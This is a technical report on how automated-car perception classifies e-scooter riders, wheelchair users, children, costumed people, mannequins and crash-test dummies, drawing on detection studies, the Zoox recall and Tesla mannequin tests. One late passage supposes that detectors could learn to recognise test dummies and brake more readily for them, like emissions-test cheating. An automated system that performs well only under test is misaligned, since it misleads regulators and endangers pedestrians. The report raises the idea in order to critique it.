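In 2021, widely used detectors could find e-scooter riders but labelled them as people on foot. Apurv, Tian and Sherony (2021), in *Detection of E-scooter Riders in Naturalistic Scenes*, added a second stage to correct this:

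1. An existing detector, YOLOv3, draws a box around each person.
2. The program makes the box three times as wide and extends it downwards by a quarter of its height, so that it will include any scooter.
3. A second network looks at the enlarged patch and decides whether the person is riding an e-scooter.

The researchers filmed 83 encounters with e-scooter riders from a car with six cameras and kept 12, from a separate day, for testing. They trained the second network on about 19,000 image patches, nearly all from the remaining encounters. In the test encounters, it correctly classified 1,137 of 1,269 patches showing riders and 1,131 of 1,228 showing other people, an accuracy of 91%.

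The complete system did worse on whole street images. It found and correctly labelled 127 of 171 riders (74%), labelled 13 as pedestrians, and failed to detect the other 31 in its first stage. Most of the failures were therefore missed detections, often of people far away, rather than confusion between riders and walkers. The first stage missed a larger share of the people who weren't riding, 37% (363 of 985) compared with 18% of riders. These figures come from only 12 encounters, so a few difficult ones could have changed them considerably.

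Scooters are low, so a parked car can easily hide them, and then nothing distinguishes a rider from a walker. Gilroy and colleagues tested this with 1,130 images, 543 of e-scooter riders and the rest of pedestrians and cyclists. Other objects hid between 0 and 99% of each person. In the rider images, the researchers had pasted these objects in. The 2021 method was right in 43.9% of cases, whereas a program that found everyone but never classified anyone as a rider would have been right in 52%.

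The paper's own method reached 59.9%. If the first box is less than 2.5 times as tall as it is wide, the person's legs may be hidden, so the program extends the box down to where the scooter should be. Replacing only the second network in the old method raised accuracy by about 2 percentage points, so most of the 16-point gain came from the new person detector and the new boxes. The paper does not separate the effects of those two changes. Accuracy still generally fell as more of the rider was hidden, and some people in the test set are so nearly out of sight that no method could be expected to classify them.

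More recent detectors do much better when developers train them with a class for these riders. For *MicroVision*, Rasch and Pai (2026) collected 8,706 images in Gothenburg, Sweden, over a full year, while walking or riding a bicycle or e-scooter. They labelled 34,866 objects in five classes. A rider and their vehicle count as one object, even when the rider is waiting at a traffic light or getting on. Someone pushing an e-scooter counts as two, a pedestrian and an e-scooter.

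The table gives the average precision of three detectors, on a scale from 0 to 1, for scenes not used in training. Each score is averaged over ten standards for how closely the detector's box must match the annotator's. The last column shows how well three annotators agreed on the class when they labelled the same 258 images, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Class | RF-DETR | YOLO11 | Faster R-CNN | Annotators' agreement |
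|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.629 | 0.597 | 0.499 | 0.811 |
| Cyclist | 0.813 | 0.766 | 0.669 | 0.922 |
| E-scooter rider | 0.889 | 0.865 | 0.789 | 0.938 |
| Bicycle without a rider | 0.597 | 0.518 | 0.431 | 0.761 |
| E-scooter without a rider | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.510 | 0.728 |

E-scooter riders had the highest score with every detector, and annotators agreed about them more than about any other class. RF-DETR scored higher on riders than on pedestrians even when Rasch and Pai compared objects of similar size, so the difference is not only due to many of the pedestrians being small figures in the background. The scores were 0.499 for riders against 0.438 for pedestrians among small objects, 0.816 against 0.673 among medium ones and 0.950 against 0.869 among large ones.

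Distance remains a problem, as the drop from 0.950 to 0.499 shows. The scores also combine several kinds of error, so they don't show how many riders the detectors labelled as pedestrians. Rasch and Pai illustrate some typical mistakes. Both leading detectors sometimes included a pulled suitcase in a pedestrian's bounding box, and RF-DETR occasionally misclassified the person pulling it. YOLO11 correctly detected pedestrians pushing bicycles but sometimes also reported a cyclist in the same place, which could make a car predict the movements of a cyclist who doesn't exist.

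It is unclear how well these results carry over to footage filmed from cars. Rasch and Pai filmed from sidewalks and cycle paths, mostly in daylight and good weather, with handlebar-mounted or handheld cameras. Car-camera images of riders are scarce. *Machine Learning in Micromobility* (Yan, Kaundanya and colleagues, 2025) reviews 19 datasets on travel by small, light vehicles and describes only one as containing e-scooter riders filmed from cars. There is even less evidence on skateboarders, since none of these three detection studies gives them a separate class.

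### The 2025 Zoox collision

On May 8, 2025, an e-scooter rider in San Francisco hit an empty Zoox robotaxi and fell beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider, who had minor injuries from the collision. Zoox paused all its driverless vehicles and recalled the software on 270 vehicles.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), which contains Zoox's own description of the defect, the robotaxi was stopped when the rider hit it, although a Reuters report in Claims Journal (2025) has it turning at low speed. Because of the defect, a car that was stationary or moving at less than 0.5 m/s could lose track of a person lying right next to it and drive off. The filing does not mention the car mislabelling the rider, for example as a pedestrian, and Engadget's *Zoox issues another software recall for its robotaxis* describes the fix as an improvement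 to tracking.

Classification therefore played no part in the defect that Zoox reported. The filing doesn't include how the system had labelled the rider before the fall, but a correct label would not have helped if the system then lost track of the person. The case is still relevant to rules for classifying road users, because a fallen rider no longer looks like a rider or like someone walking. A rule that defines pedestrians as upright and riders as people on a device leaves out someone lying in the road, who needs the car to stay still.

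### Four ways to classify riders

Developers can count these riders as pedestrians or cyclists, give them their own class, or record their speed separately from the class.

Counting riders of small devices as pedestrians is the easiest choice. Detectors trained on people already find many of them, and they are just as unprotected as people on foot. Crash records also provide some support. *A Configurable Simulation Framework for Safety Assessment of Vulnerable Road Users* (2025) cites an analysis of US data in which e-scooter riders' collisions resembled those of pedestrians, especially at night and at junctions without signals. But this analysis describes the circumstances of crashes, mostly with human drivers, and an automated car still needs to know how fast the rider is moving. A combined class can also hide poor detection of riders. If riders make up 2% of the "pedestrians" in a test,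 a detector could miss every one of them and still find 98% of the class.

Classifying riders as cyclists lets the car estimate their speed much more accurately. But path prediction often relies on cyclists following lanes, an assumption that contributed to the fatal crash in Tempe. In Trondheim, 28% of the e-scooter riders were on sidewalks and another 22% were in a pedestrian zone. Those shares depend partly on which streets the researchers chose, but they suggest that a model of cyclists on roads would be wrong about many riders. The cyclist class is an even worse fit for a child on a kick scooter.

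A separate class lets developers give riders their own motion model, as Hetzel and colleagues did for e-scooters. The Gothenburg results suggest that both annotators and detectors can apply such a class reliably at close range. However, a separate class requires enough examples, and a narrow one soon becomes outdated. Rasch and Pai left out monowheels (motorised single wheels that people ride standing up) because they were uncommon in Sweden. A detector with classes only for pedestrians, cyclists and e-scooter riders has no correct label for someone on a monowheel or a skateboard. At a distance, where the scooter is only a few pixels wide, the label may also alternate between "pedestrian" and "e-scooter rider", so the tracker has to keep the person's history through each change.

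A speed attribute works for any device, including ones not yet invented, and needs no new training images because the tracker already estimates speed. But it gives only current speed. A rider waiting at the kerb has the same speed as a pedestrian waiting beside her, but a few seconds after they set off she could be several metres ahead. Speed also can't distinguish a runner from a slow scooter rider, although the runner can stop and turn much more sharply.

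Combining the last two arrangements is probably the most practical choice, with one broad class for anyone riding a small wheeled device and the measured speed recorded separately. The car can then use the class to predict that a stationary person could soon be moving at cycling speed, while still tracking how fast that person is moving now. Pooling scooters, skateboards and monowheels gives the detector more examples to learn from and allows new devices to be added to the same class. Annotators can still note the type of device when they can see it. The class puts a child on a kick scooter together with an adult on a 45 km/h machine, but the measured speed separates them once both are moving. While the device is hidden or too far away to recognise, the car can plan for the person being either a walker or a rider.

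A test of rider detection should report recall for riders separately from recall for pedestrians, and break it down by distance and by how much of the device is visible. It should also run the complete system on whole street images, because a score on patches cut out in advance, like Apurv and colleagues' 91%, leaves out every rider the first stage missed.

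## Wheelchair users, children and people in costume

Wheelchair users, children and people in costume differ from the typical pedestrian in ways that should never reduce their protection. A wheelchair user sits low and moves on wheels, a child is short and may run without warning, and someone dressed as a bear may not look human. The car has to detect these people and predict their movements well enough to avoid them, regardless of how they are classified.

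### Size, posture and hidden legs

Most people in a detector's training images are adults standing or walking. Anyone with a different height or outline is harder to recognise, partly because the images include fewer examples of such people and partly because there is less of them to see.

A car detects a child later than an adult simply because the child is smaller. Suppose a detector can recognise a person only when they appear at least 60 pixels tall, and the camera shows a 1-metre object 1 metre away as 1,500 pixels tall. The detector can recognise a 1.75-metre adult at 1.75 × 1,500 ÷ 60 = 44 metres, but a 1.1-metre child only at 27.5 metres. At 50 km/h, the car covers the difference in 1.2 seconds. Parked cars make this worse because a metre-high bonnet hides an adult's legs but nearly all of the child.

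Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, measured how much posture and hidden limbs affect pedestrian detection. They ran eight detectors on EuroCity images in which annotators had marked 17 points on each body, such as knees and elbows, and noted which were hidden. The sample contained 194,909 pedestrians, all more than 60 pixels tall. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22.5% of them on average. The table shows how much the average miss rate rose for some groups.

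| Group | Compared with | Rise in miss rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Hip, knee or ankle hidden | same joint visible | 21.1 |
| Shoulder, elbow or wrist hidden | same joint visible | 12.2 |
| Eye, ear or nose hidden | same feature visible | 4.7 |
| Legs straight and together | legs apart or bent | 6.8 |
| Arms straight | an arm bent | 4.9 |
| Seen from the side | seen from behind | 6.3 |
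| Seen from the side | seen from the front | 3.0 |

People with straight legs held together are often standing still, perhaps waiting to cross, and people seen from the side are often already crossing. Some of the people the detectors missed most are therefore ones a car particularly needs to notice. The gaps in detection between postures were about as large among people more than 110 pixels tall, so distant, blurry figures don't explain them.

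Scarce training data doesn't fully explain the detectors' misses either. Three-quarters of the pedestrians had straight arms, yet the detectors missed them more often than those with a bent arm. A bent arm may make a pedestrian's outline more distinctive.

Someone whose knees are behind a parked car usually has hidden ankles too, so the 21 points for hidden joints are not the effect of losing one joint alone. The sample probably contains no wheelchair users, because EuroCity Persons labels them as riders.

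Engineers can reduce the problem by training or choosing detectors specifically for pedestrians. A hidden left hip raised the miss rate of YOLOv12-S, a small general-purpose detector, by 25.8 percentage points, but by only 16.4 points after further training on pedestrian images. The increase was 5.7 points for Cascade R-CNN, a detector built for pedestrians.

### Children

Khoshkdahan and colleagues did not sort people by age, but they cite a 2019 study by Brandao in which detectors missed children about 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults. The ratio doesn't show why. If detectors miss children because they look small, a sharper camera or a slower car would help. If a detector has learned adult proportions, it needs to be trained on more pictures of children.

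*Bias Behind the Wheel* (2025), by Li and colleagues, tested pedestrian detectors for differences by age, gender and skin tone in varying weather and found stronger biases at night. The detectors' miss rate was 1.19% higher for women than for men. People labelled the pedestrians by hand, which limited the study to fewer than 5,000 in each dataset. That is enough to compare men and women, but children are a small share of the people on most streets. If 5% of 5,000 pedestrians were children and a fifth of those appeared at night, the night sample would include only 50 children, too few to measure a gap of a few percentage points. Annotators also have to judge age by eye, and a short adult in the distance can look like a child.

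A child's movement is also harder to predict once the car has detected her. A path predictor trained mostly on adults will tend to predict steady walking, which is not how a child chasing a ball moves. Testers can reproduce some of this movement with a child-sized dummy on a moving platform, but the dummy follows a path they chose in advance.

### Wheelchair users in simulation

The first large test of how well detectors outline wheelchair users used simulated images. For *X-World* (2021), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues added wheelchairs and canes to CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and generated 72,000 labelled street images. These contained 224,951 pedestrians, including 18,803 wheelchair users and 25,575 cane users. The researchers argued that real recordings could not supply such numbers because people with disabilities were "entirely absent" from large datasets. This overstates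 the gap, since EuroCity Persons labels wheelchairs, but such examples are certainly rare.

They then used a detector to outline every person, without having it distinguish wheelchair users from anyone else. One version was trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and another on Cityscapes. The scores are average precision, from 0 to 100.

| Training images | Pedestrians without aids | Wheelchair users | Cane users |
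|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 30.2 | 8.9 | 36.0 |
| COCO, then simulated | 62.8 | 31.3 | 47.4 |
| Cityscapes | 19.4 | 1.2 | 24.4 |
| Cityscapes, then simulated | 63.0 | 31.5 | 48.0 |

The score of 1.2 is close to complete failure. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the detector trained on COCO did better because COCO's photographs are more varied. The labelling rule may also have contributed, since Cityscapes counts wheelchair users as riders and so trains a detector not to classify them as persons.

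Adding thousands of simulated examples helped, but the detector still scored half as well on wheelchair users as on other pedestrians. It also did worse on wheelchair designs that were not in its training data. In a second experiment, which treated wheelchair users as a separate class, the score for that class was 38.0 in a new town with wheelchair designs from the training data, and 26.0 when the designs were also new.

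To test detection on real images, the researchers labelled 383 images from online videos, including 264 wheelchair users. A detector trained on COCO scored 22.5 on wheelchair users. Further training on simulated images alone reduced the score to 5.1. Training on real images instead raised it to 28.2, and combining real and simulated images raised it slightly further, to 30.3. Typical errors included mistaking wheelchairs for bicycles and cyclists for wheelchair users.

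### Wheelchair users in a car park

Five years later, detectors trained on real footage of wheelchairs scored higher on wheelchair users than on ordinary pedestrians. Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) created the *PMMA* dataset at Polytechnique Montréal by filming volunteers with three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes in the university's car park. They labelled more than 28,000 images using nine categories. The table gives average precision for the two detectors with the best overall scores.

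| Category | YOLOX | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian without an aid | 44.1 | 36.5 |
| Cane user | 8.8 | 8.7 |
| Person walking with a walker | 34.4 | 52.2 |
| Person resting with a walker | 53.9 | 48.6 |
| Person propelling their own wheelchair | 72.2 | 62.2 |
| Person pushing an empty wheelchair | 27.3 | 44.2 |
| Occupied wheelchair and pusher, as a group | 74.4 | 74.0 |
| The pusher in that group | 59.9 | 58.5 |
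| The seated person in that group | 70.8 | 59.7 |

When one person pushes another in a wheelchair, the annotators draw three boxes: one around the pusher, one around the seated person and the wheelchair, and one around both people and the wheelchair. Zoox proposed a similar arrangement for strollers in its patent application, but the outer box for a wheelchair contains two people.

Wheelchairs are large and have a distinctive shape, which probably explains the high scores. Canes are thin, and the detectors often confused cane users with pedestrians who had no aid. This counts as an error even though the detector found a person in the right place. The score of 8.8 for cane users therefore reflects difficulty distinguishing them from other pedestrians, and doesn't mean that the detectors failed to see them.

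The results may also understate how well detectors find partly hidden people. YOLOX's average precision fell from 56.0 for fully visible people to 13.4 for partly hidden ones, but its recall rose from 80% to 85%. One likely reason is that the scoring for partly hidden people counted correct detections of fully visible people as false.

Liu and colleagues tested trackers as well, using a score from 0 to 100 that combines finding people with keeping their identities. The results depended heavily on the recording:

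- On a clip from a recording that had also supplied training images, the best combination scored 79.4. It produced 34 identities where the annotators had marked 17.
- On a clip from a recording that had supplied none, the best combination scored 54.9. It produced 451 identities where the annotators had marked 35.

In the second clip, the tracker produced about 13 identities for each real one. Some of the extra identities may be false detections, but each of the rest means the tracker lost a real person's history. For cane users alone, the best score was 61.4 on the first clip and 7.3 on the second.

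The score of 72.2 comes from only two tracks, because the annotators marked just one person propelling their own wheelchair in each test clip. The training and test images also show the same car park on the same day, with the same few wheelchairs, and the X-World results suggest that scores would drop with unfamiliar wheelchairs. The camera was on a pole 4 metres high, so parked cars blocked much less of its view than they would for a camera on a car.

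The volunteers were graduate students acting out scenarios. None of them normally uses a mobility aid, so they may not have reproduced the ways experienced users move.

### The woman who moves backwards

A standard example in writing about disability and automated cars comes from Jutta Treviranus of OCAD University in Toronto. In her story, a woman propels her wheelchair backwards with her feet, and an automated car's software directs the car to drive into her.

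Moura (2022) gives the fullest retelling in *Addressing Disability & Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles*, a brief for the Disability Rights Education & Defense Fund. The brief's reference list includes a Medium post that Treviranus published on October 31, 2018. In Moura's account, a researcher gave a model "visual captures" of her friend. The model did not recognise the friend as a person and indicated that the vehicle should proceed through the intersection, which would have meant hitting her. So the software was tested on recorded images, and no car drove at anyone. Moura calls the account "anecdotal evidence".

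*Considerations for AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (Trewin, Basson and colleagues, 2019), which Treviranus co-wrote, also mentions the friend, but not a test. It summarises an October 2018 workshop at which an unnamed participant described a friend who gets around this way, as an example of someone automated vehicles must recognise.

Later versions are more definite. The American Foundation for the Blind (AFB) credits Treviranus with an experiment in which a simulated vehicle "consistently collided" with the woman. Nonprofit Quarterly quotes Moura but generalizes from the case, claiming that self-driving cars' sensors register people only if they move as expected. That claim about sensors is wrong, because lidar returns points from a wheelchair whichever way it rolls. The failure occurs later, when software interprets those points.

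Moura's account doesn't include the model's name or the number of images. It also doesn't include how the model responded to someone rolling forwards, so the cause could have been the direction of travel, the wheelchair or something else in the images. The case is good evidence that such a failure is possible, but not of how often it happens in current cars.

1Cademy's *Disability as an AI Outlier*, a page of anonymous study notes, adds that later models trained on wheelchair users ran the woman over with "greater confidence" because they predicted that wheelchairs would always move forwards. This is a weak source for what happened, but the mechanism is plausible. Suppose she is rolling backwards across a street at 1 metre per second, facing the kerb she left. A system that predicts wheelchairs will go where they face will place her 2 metres closer to that kerb after two seconds. She will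 actually be 2 metres farther from it, possibly in the car's lane, so the prediction will be wrong by 4 metres.

More pictures of wheelchair users would not fix this error if nearly all of them showed people moving forwards. The tracker can fix it by measuring which way the wheelchair user is moving, unless the forecast gives the label priority over that measurement, as it did in Tempe.

### People in costume

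A costume changes a person's appearance but usually has little effect on how they walk. A mask hides the face, fur or cardboard hides the outline of the arms, and a long robe or dinosaur suit covers the legs. Lidar still returns a cluster of points about the size of a person, although an inflatable suit can make it much wider. Radar still detects an object approaching at walking pace.

The study of hidden joints gives some reason for concern, since a robe hides the hips, knees and ankles, and hiding those joints raised miss rates most. The study is only an analogy, because in street images a car or another pedestrian often hides someone's legs, and the detector has seen both many times. A costume is an unfamiliar surface, so its effect could be larger or smaller. A child in costume is also short, which could make detection harder.

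If the camera doesn't recognise a person but the lidar detects an object, the system may label that person "unknown". Under Autoware's defaults, the car would then take less care around them.

A system can guard against this without recognising costumes by treating any person-sized object that moves under its own power as a pedestrian until it has good evidence otherwise. The drawback is that the car will also give large dogs some extra room. The rule is less useful when someone in a bear suit stands still beside an inflatable garden decoration, but if the car tracked her as she walked to the kerb, that history distinguishes her from the decoration.

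Annotators need no new rule for costumes, because the Cityscapes definition of a person begins with "all humans", which includes a human in a bear suit. Testers could measure how a costume affects detection by having the same volunteer walk the same route in ordinary clothes and then in costume, and comparing the distances at which the car first detects her reliably.

### A class or an attribute

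An automated car doesn't need to label costumes while driving, because it should treat a pedestrian dressed as a bear like any other pedestrian. But knowing that someone is a wheelchair user or a child can change what the car should do. Hetzel and colleagues gave wheelchair users their own motion model, and a planner might reasonably slow down more for a child at the kerb than for an adult.

Automated vehicles sometimes need to recognise a wheelchair as well as the person using it. Zhang and colleagues describe how Starship Technologies paused its delivery robots at the University of Pittsburgh in 2019, days after launching them. A robot waiting to cross had stopped on the kerb ramp, and a student in a wheelchair reportedly had to wait in moving traffic because she could not get onto the sidewalk. A robot that recognised her only as a pedestrian might have treated her as able to step up beside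 it. A robotaxi that stops across a ramp can cause the same problem.

A separate class for wheelchair users is a risky way to supply this information, because in a detector whose scores must add up to one, it can lower the score for "pedestrian". For example, a seated figure might score 0.45 for pedestrian, 0.40 for wheelchair user and 0.15 for background. A car that acts only on scores above 0.5 would then report nobody, although the two scores for a person total 0.85. With a single class for both and an attribute for the wheelchair, the system would report a person at 0.85, and only the attribute would be uncertain.

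Separate classes also divide examples that are already scarce. Liu and colleagues split wheelchairs and the people around them into five categories, and someone with a walker changes category when they stop to rest. They note that the categories can be merged, and most developers of driving systems should probably do so, at least for detection. Resting is better recorded as an attribute because it can change from one second to the next.

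How the planner uses the label also matters. Moura warns that an algorithm for unavoidable collisions could harm disabled people if it took account of health or estimated each person's chance of survival. A car can't do this with a property it never records. *Disability, Bias, and AI* (Whittaker, Alper and colleagues, 2019) asks whether AI systems create fixed categories that marginalise people who don't fit them, "(or those who do)". On the road, a wheelchair user who doesn't match the class may go undetected, and one who matches it perfectly may get a worse forecast, like the woman who moves backwards.

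Removing the label would not make the treatment equal. Trewin and colleagues cite work by Williams, Brooks and Shmargad showing that racial discrimination can arise in hiring and education without any record of race, and that the missing record makes it harder to detect. Similarly, testers need wheelchair users to be labelled in the test data to tell whether a detector misses them, even where the car doesn't need the label.

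Moura wants datasets to identify disabled people accurately, but points out that they already face excess surveillance and that data about their disabilities can expose them to discrimination. Using actors, as in Montréal, avoids these risks but makes the dataset unlikely to include a wheelchair user who moves backwards. Paying wheelchair users to take part, with their consent, would be slower but probably better.

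Annotators can limit the intrusion by recording what is visible and relevant to driving, such as a wheelchair, a walker or a child's height, and leaving out any diagnosis. Whittaker and colleagues describe a "social model" of disability, which locates the problem in the surroundings instead of the body. It suits this purpose well because an automated car has to allow for a wheelchair user being unable to climb a kerb, whatever her diagnosis.

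An attribute such as "wheelchair" or "child" should add to a pedestrian's protection and never reduce it. A planner could use "wheelchair" to keep a ramp clear or "child" to approach more slowly. It should be much more cautious about using either to rule out a movement by the pedestrian, because engineers are most likely to have left out the movements of people who are rare in the training data.

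## Mannequins, statues and crash-test dummies

Unlike a person in a bear suit, who may not look human, a shop mannequin looks human but isn't. Ideally, an automated car would ignore the mannequin. But it has to brake for a test dummy as it would for a child, because testers can't put real children in its path. Its sensors may be unable to tell either object from a person standing still. Human annotators have trouble too. Dendorfer and colleagues list objects that closely resemble people among the cases where they expect even humans may disagree on the right answer.

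### How a dummy imitates a person

The international standard ISO 19206-2 (ISO, 2018) specifies pedestrian dummies in the same two sizes as the US braking standard. The man is posed walking and leans about 5 degrees from upright, and the child is posed running and leans about 12 degrees. A carrier, such as a low motorised platform or a set of cables, moves the dummy along its path.

For cameras, the dummy has a matt, skin-coloured finish and loose clothes, preferably a black T-shirt and blue jeans. The carrier should be transparent or match the road, and the shoes should be no more than 25 millimetres above the road surface. Lidar relies more on how well the dummy's surface reflects infrared light, which people can't judge by eye.

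Matching a person's radar reflection takes more work, because a dummy soft enough to hit at 60 km/h without seriously damaging the car doesn't naturally reflect radar as a body does. Engineers measure the reflections from real people at different distances, then set upper and lower limits and check that the dummy stays between them. Dummies with moving legs must also reproduce the range of speeds that radar measures from a real walker. Their legs must follow the phases of a human stride, and the dummy "shall not appear to levitate" or walk on the spot. Moving arms are optional, because real pedestrians don't always swing theirs.

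Imitating body heat is optional too, and the dummies in common use in 2018 didn't do it. ISO confirmed this edition in 2024 and added a revision project to its work programme that October.

If a car stops for such a dummy, its sensors can detect an object with these properties and its brakes can respond in time. Testers can repeat the run exactly, which they couldn't do with a volunteer even if using one were safe. A failure is also informative, since a car that hits a well-made dummy can't be trusted to avoid a child on the same path.

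Passing a test with a dummy is weaker evidence of how a system will respond to people who differ from the dummy. The standard includes a walking adult and a running child but no pose for someone waiting at a kerb, and Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that detectors more often missed people whose legs were straight and together. *CarlaNCAP* (2025), which presents a set of simulated braking tests, argues for simulation partly because real dummies move unrealistically, which makes results harder to interpret.

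### Behind glass, on the pavement, in the lane

An automated car can usually choose how to respond to a human-shaped object without determining whether it is human, because the object's position and movement matter more.

A mannequin might stand 1 metre behind a shop window, with a 3-metre sidewalk outside. A person in the same place would have to go out through the door to reach the road. Even if they could walk straight through the glass at 1.5 metres per second, they would take 2.7 seconds to reach the kerb. The car has no reason to slow down for a person standing there, and therefore none to slow down for the mannequin.

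This works only if the system locates the figure correctly. Lidar can measure the shopfront around the window, but a system that relies on cameras has to estimate the distance, and a 2-metre error would put the mannequin on the sidewalk. A map of building fronts would help catch that mistake.

A life-size bronze statue half a metre from the kerb is a harder case, because nothing separates it from the road. The car can't rule out a person just because the figure is still, since someone reading a phone or a street performer painted bronze may also stand still. It should slow down in case the figure is a person, because the delay is small and the car can stop in a much shorter distance. Driving 50 metres at 30 km/h instead of 50 takes an extra 2.4 seconds, and the braking distance at 7 m/s² falls from about 14 metres to 5.

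Over several weeks, a fleet of cars can record the same shape standing in the same pose at the same spot, day and night. Engineers can then mark it on the map as a statue so that the cars no longer slow down for it. The map entry should cover only the statue's shape, because if it also covered the pavement around it, the cars might overlook a tourist posing beside the statue.

A statue beside a crosswalk could also leave a car waiting forever, unless the car has a timeout like Autoware's. *Zeus* (Burnett, Qian and colleagues, 2020) describes a student self-driving contest with a similar rule. Cars had to stop for a dummy waiting at a crosswalk, but drive on if it stayed still for more than five seconds. Real people sometimes stand still for longer than that, so a car should set off slowly and keep monitoring them.

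In the third placement, the human-shaped object is in the car's lane. It could be a child, a test dummy or a mannequin that fell off a van. If the car can stop safely, it should stop for any of them. Classifying the object as a mannequin would gain very little, because driving over a mannequin can damage the car, and a wrong classification could kill someone. What the object is matters only after the car has stopped and has to either wait or steer around it.

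### The mannequin demonstrations

The best-known public dispute over mannequins concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, accelerates and brakes but requires the driver to supervise it. The Dawn Project, a campaign group, tested it on a Californian racetrack on June 21, 2022, according to IoT World Today's *The shocking video shows the vehicle consistently hitting a child-sized mannequin* (2022). A professional driver took a Tesla towards a stationary, child-sized mannequin, and the published video shows the car hitting it three times.

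The group's backer, Dan O'Dowd, is hardly neutral. Stumpf (2022) explains in *Controversy Erupts Over Video of FSD Tesla Striking Child Mannequin* that O'Dowd runs a software company that competes with Tesla in this field and had campaigned for a ban on FSD.

Critics first objected that FSD wasn't on. The news site Electrek pointed out that the car's screen showed no Autopilot icon and the line marking its planned path was grey. The Dawn Project replied with footage from inside the car, in which the system appeared to be engaged, and a sworn statement from the driver. Tesla's lawyers sent a letter demanding that the group take the video down. They wrote that the tests "misuse and misrepresent the capabilities of Tesla's technology" and disregarded testing by independent agencies (Hetzner, 2022, *Elon Musk deploys team of lawyers to scrub damaging Tesla self-driving video*). But tests such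 as Euro NCAP's assess automatic emergency braking, not FSD.

Tesla owners then ran their own versions, and Stumpf describes the results as mixed, with some cars avoiding the mannequins and others hitting them. CarAdvice's *Children used to “prove” Tesla pedestrian avoidance tech* (2022) reports that one owner used his son and daughter, both apparently under 10. The car stopped for them, but two children on one occasion are very little evidence, and the test exposed them to the risk that dummies are meant to avoid.

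The Dawn Project (2022) repeated its test that October on a public road and filmed the car's display on every run, which met some of the objections. Its staff pulled mannequins across the road in front of the car, which was travelling at 15 to 55 mph and hit them in all 15 runs. The group's announcement omits how far away the car was when each mannequin started to move, so readers can't tell how many collisions were avoidable. At a deceleration of 7 m/s², a car needs 43 metres to stop from 55 mph but only about 3 metres from 15 mph, so the low-speed collisions are more worrying. The mannequin that the car hit at 15 mph was 29 inches (74 cm) tall, about the height of a one-year-old and much smaller than the child in the ISO standard.

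In 2025, the group tested a Model Y with a newer version, FSD 13.2.9, according to Jalopnik. In all eight runs, the car drove past a stopped school bus with its stop sign out and hit a child-sized dummy crossing the road. Dnistran (2025), in *Tesla Model Y Driving On FSD Knocks Down Kid-Sized Dummies*, reports that the car was going about 20 mph and braked to a stop, but too late. After running over one of the dummies, it continued on its route.

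Some commenters replied that no human could have braked in time, which may be true, since a car at 20 mph needs nearly 6 metres to stop even if the brakes act at once. But US drivers have to stop for a school bus with its stop sign out, and a car that had obeyed the sign would never have reached the dummy. Other commenters suggested that the car could tell a dummy from a real child, but that would not explain why it braked.

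Carscoops makes a fairer objection, that Tesla intends FSD for a fully attentive driver, who might well have stopped for the bus. That is a good defence of the product as Tesla sells it, but a weaker one of the software alone, which Tesla was about to use in its robotaxis.

A more independent test came from Dongchedi, a Chinese car-news outlet, in July 2025. Electrek's *Tesla tops 2nd Chinese self-driving test, with deadly results from some brands* describes how Dongchedi closed public roads and put 26 cars with driver-assistance systems through nine city scenarios. In one, child mannequins ran out in front of the car after two scooters had stopped to let them cross. Eleven cars hit the mannequins, but the two Teslas did not. The Model X had the best overall result, with no collision in eight of the nine scenarios.

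Dongchedi gave each car only one attempt at each scenario, as iChongqing notes, and ran all of these tests in daylight and good weather. Its results don't contradict the Dawn Project's, because the scenes and the software were different. They show that a Tesla can stop for child-sized mannequins, which makes it harder to argue that Teslas hit mannequins because their software classifies them as not real. A smaller test also weakens that argument. InsideEVs reports that a YouTube host's Cybertruck nearly drove over a mannequin before he intervened, and that it also drove dangerously close to a real person.

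Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard supporting its application for European approval, gives a pass rate of 99.7% at crosswalks on fixed routes through real streets in six cities. The figure is useful, but Tesla ran the tests itself and counts every encounter with a crosswalk, whether or not a pedestrian is involved. Children run out from behind buses too rarely on ordinary routes for such a figure to reveal much about how the system handles them, so somebody still has to test with dummies.

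### Learning to recognise the test

Carmakers have a commercial reason to train their detectors to recognise dummies. *Augmented Reality based Simulated Data (ARSim) with multi-view consistency* (Anwar, Choe and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the key perception task for a Euro NCAP safety rating. The researchers, most of them at the chipmaker NVIDIA, inserted computer-generated copies of four Euro NCAP dummies into about 50,000 real street scenes, covering 21 of the test scenarios. A detector trained only on these scenes had an average precision of 0.52 for the "person" class on real recordings of dummies, compared with 0.10 for one trained only on fully computer-generated scenes. Adding either kind of scene to 2.2 million real ones also improved the detection of dummies.

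These scores don't measure how well the detector finds people. In a separate experiment, Anwar and colleagues added other synthetic pedestrians and cyclists to the training data and tested the detector on ordinary street recordings. Average precision for people rose only from 0.807 to 0.818. They attribute the small gain partly to the variety of real people and partly to the already high score. Dummies vary much less, so a carmaker could raise its test results considerably without making its cars much safer.

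A detector could also learn to tell dummies from people. The recommended black T-shirt and blue jeans, the fixed posture and the carrier under the feet are all clues. A thermal camera would make this easier, since an unheated dummy is about as warm as its surroundings. A carmaker could then program the car to brake more readily for dummies than for people, much as Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions during official tests. No evidence in this report suggests that any carmaker has done this. But a network could learn some of this bias without anyone intending it, if its training images of emergencies mostly show dummies.

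The opposite use, recognising mannequins in order to ignore them, is more tempting and probably more dangerous. Suppose a detector distinguishes mannequins from motionless people correctly 99% of the time, and a car passes 1,000 motionless people on open pavements for every mannequin. The detector will label 10 of those people as mannequins, along with the one real mannequin, so about 91% of the figures it labels as mannequins will be people. Behind shop windows, most motionless figures are mannequins and the label would usually be right, but the car can already ignore those figures because of where they are.

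A perception requirement should therefore treat "mannequin" and "dummy" as attributes, like "wheelchair" and "child". The system may report them, but they must never make the car less careful around an object that could reach its path. The car would then also treat test dummies properly without having to recognise them.

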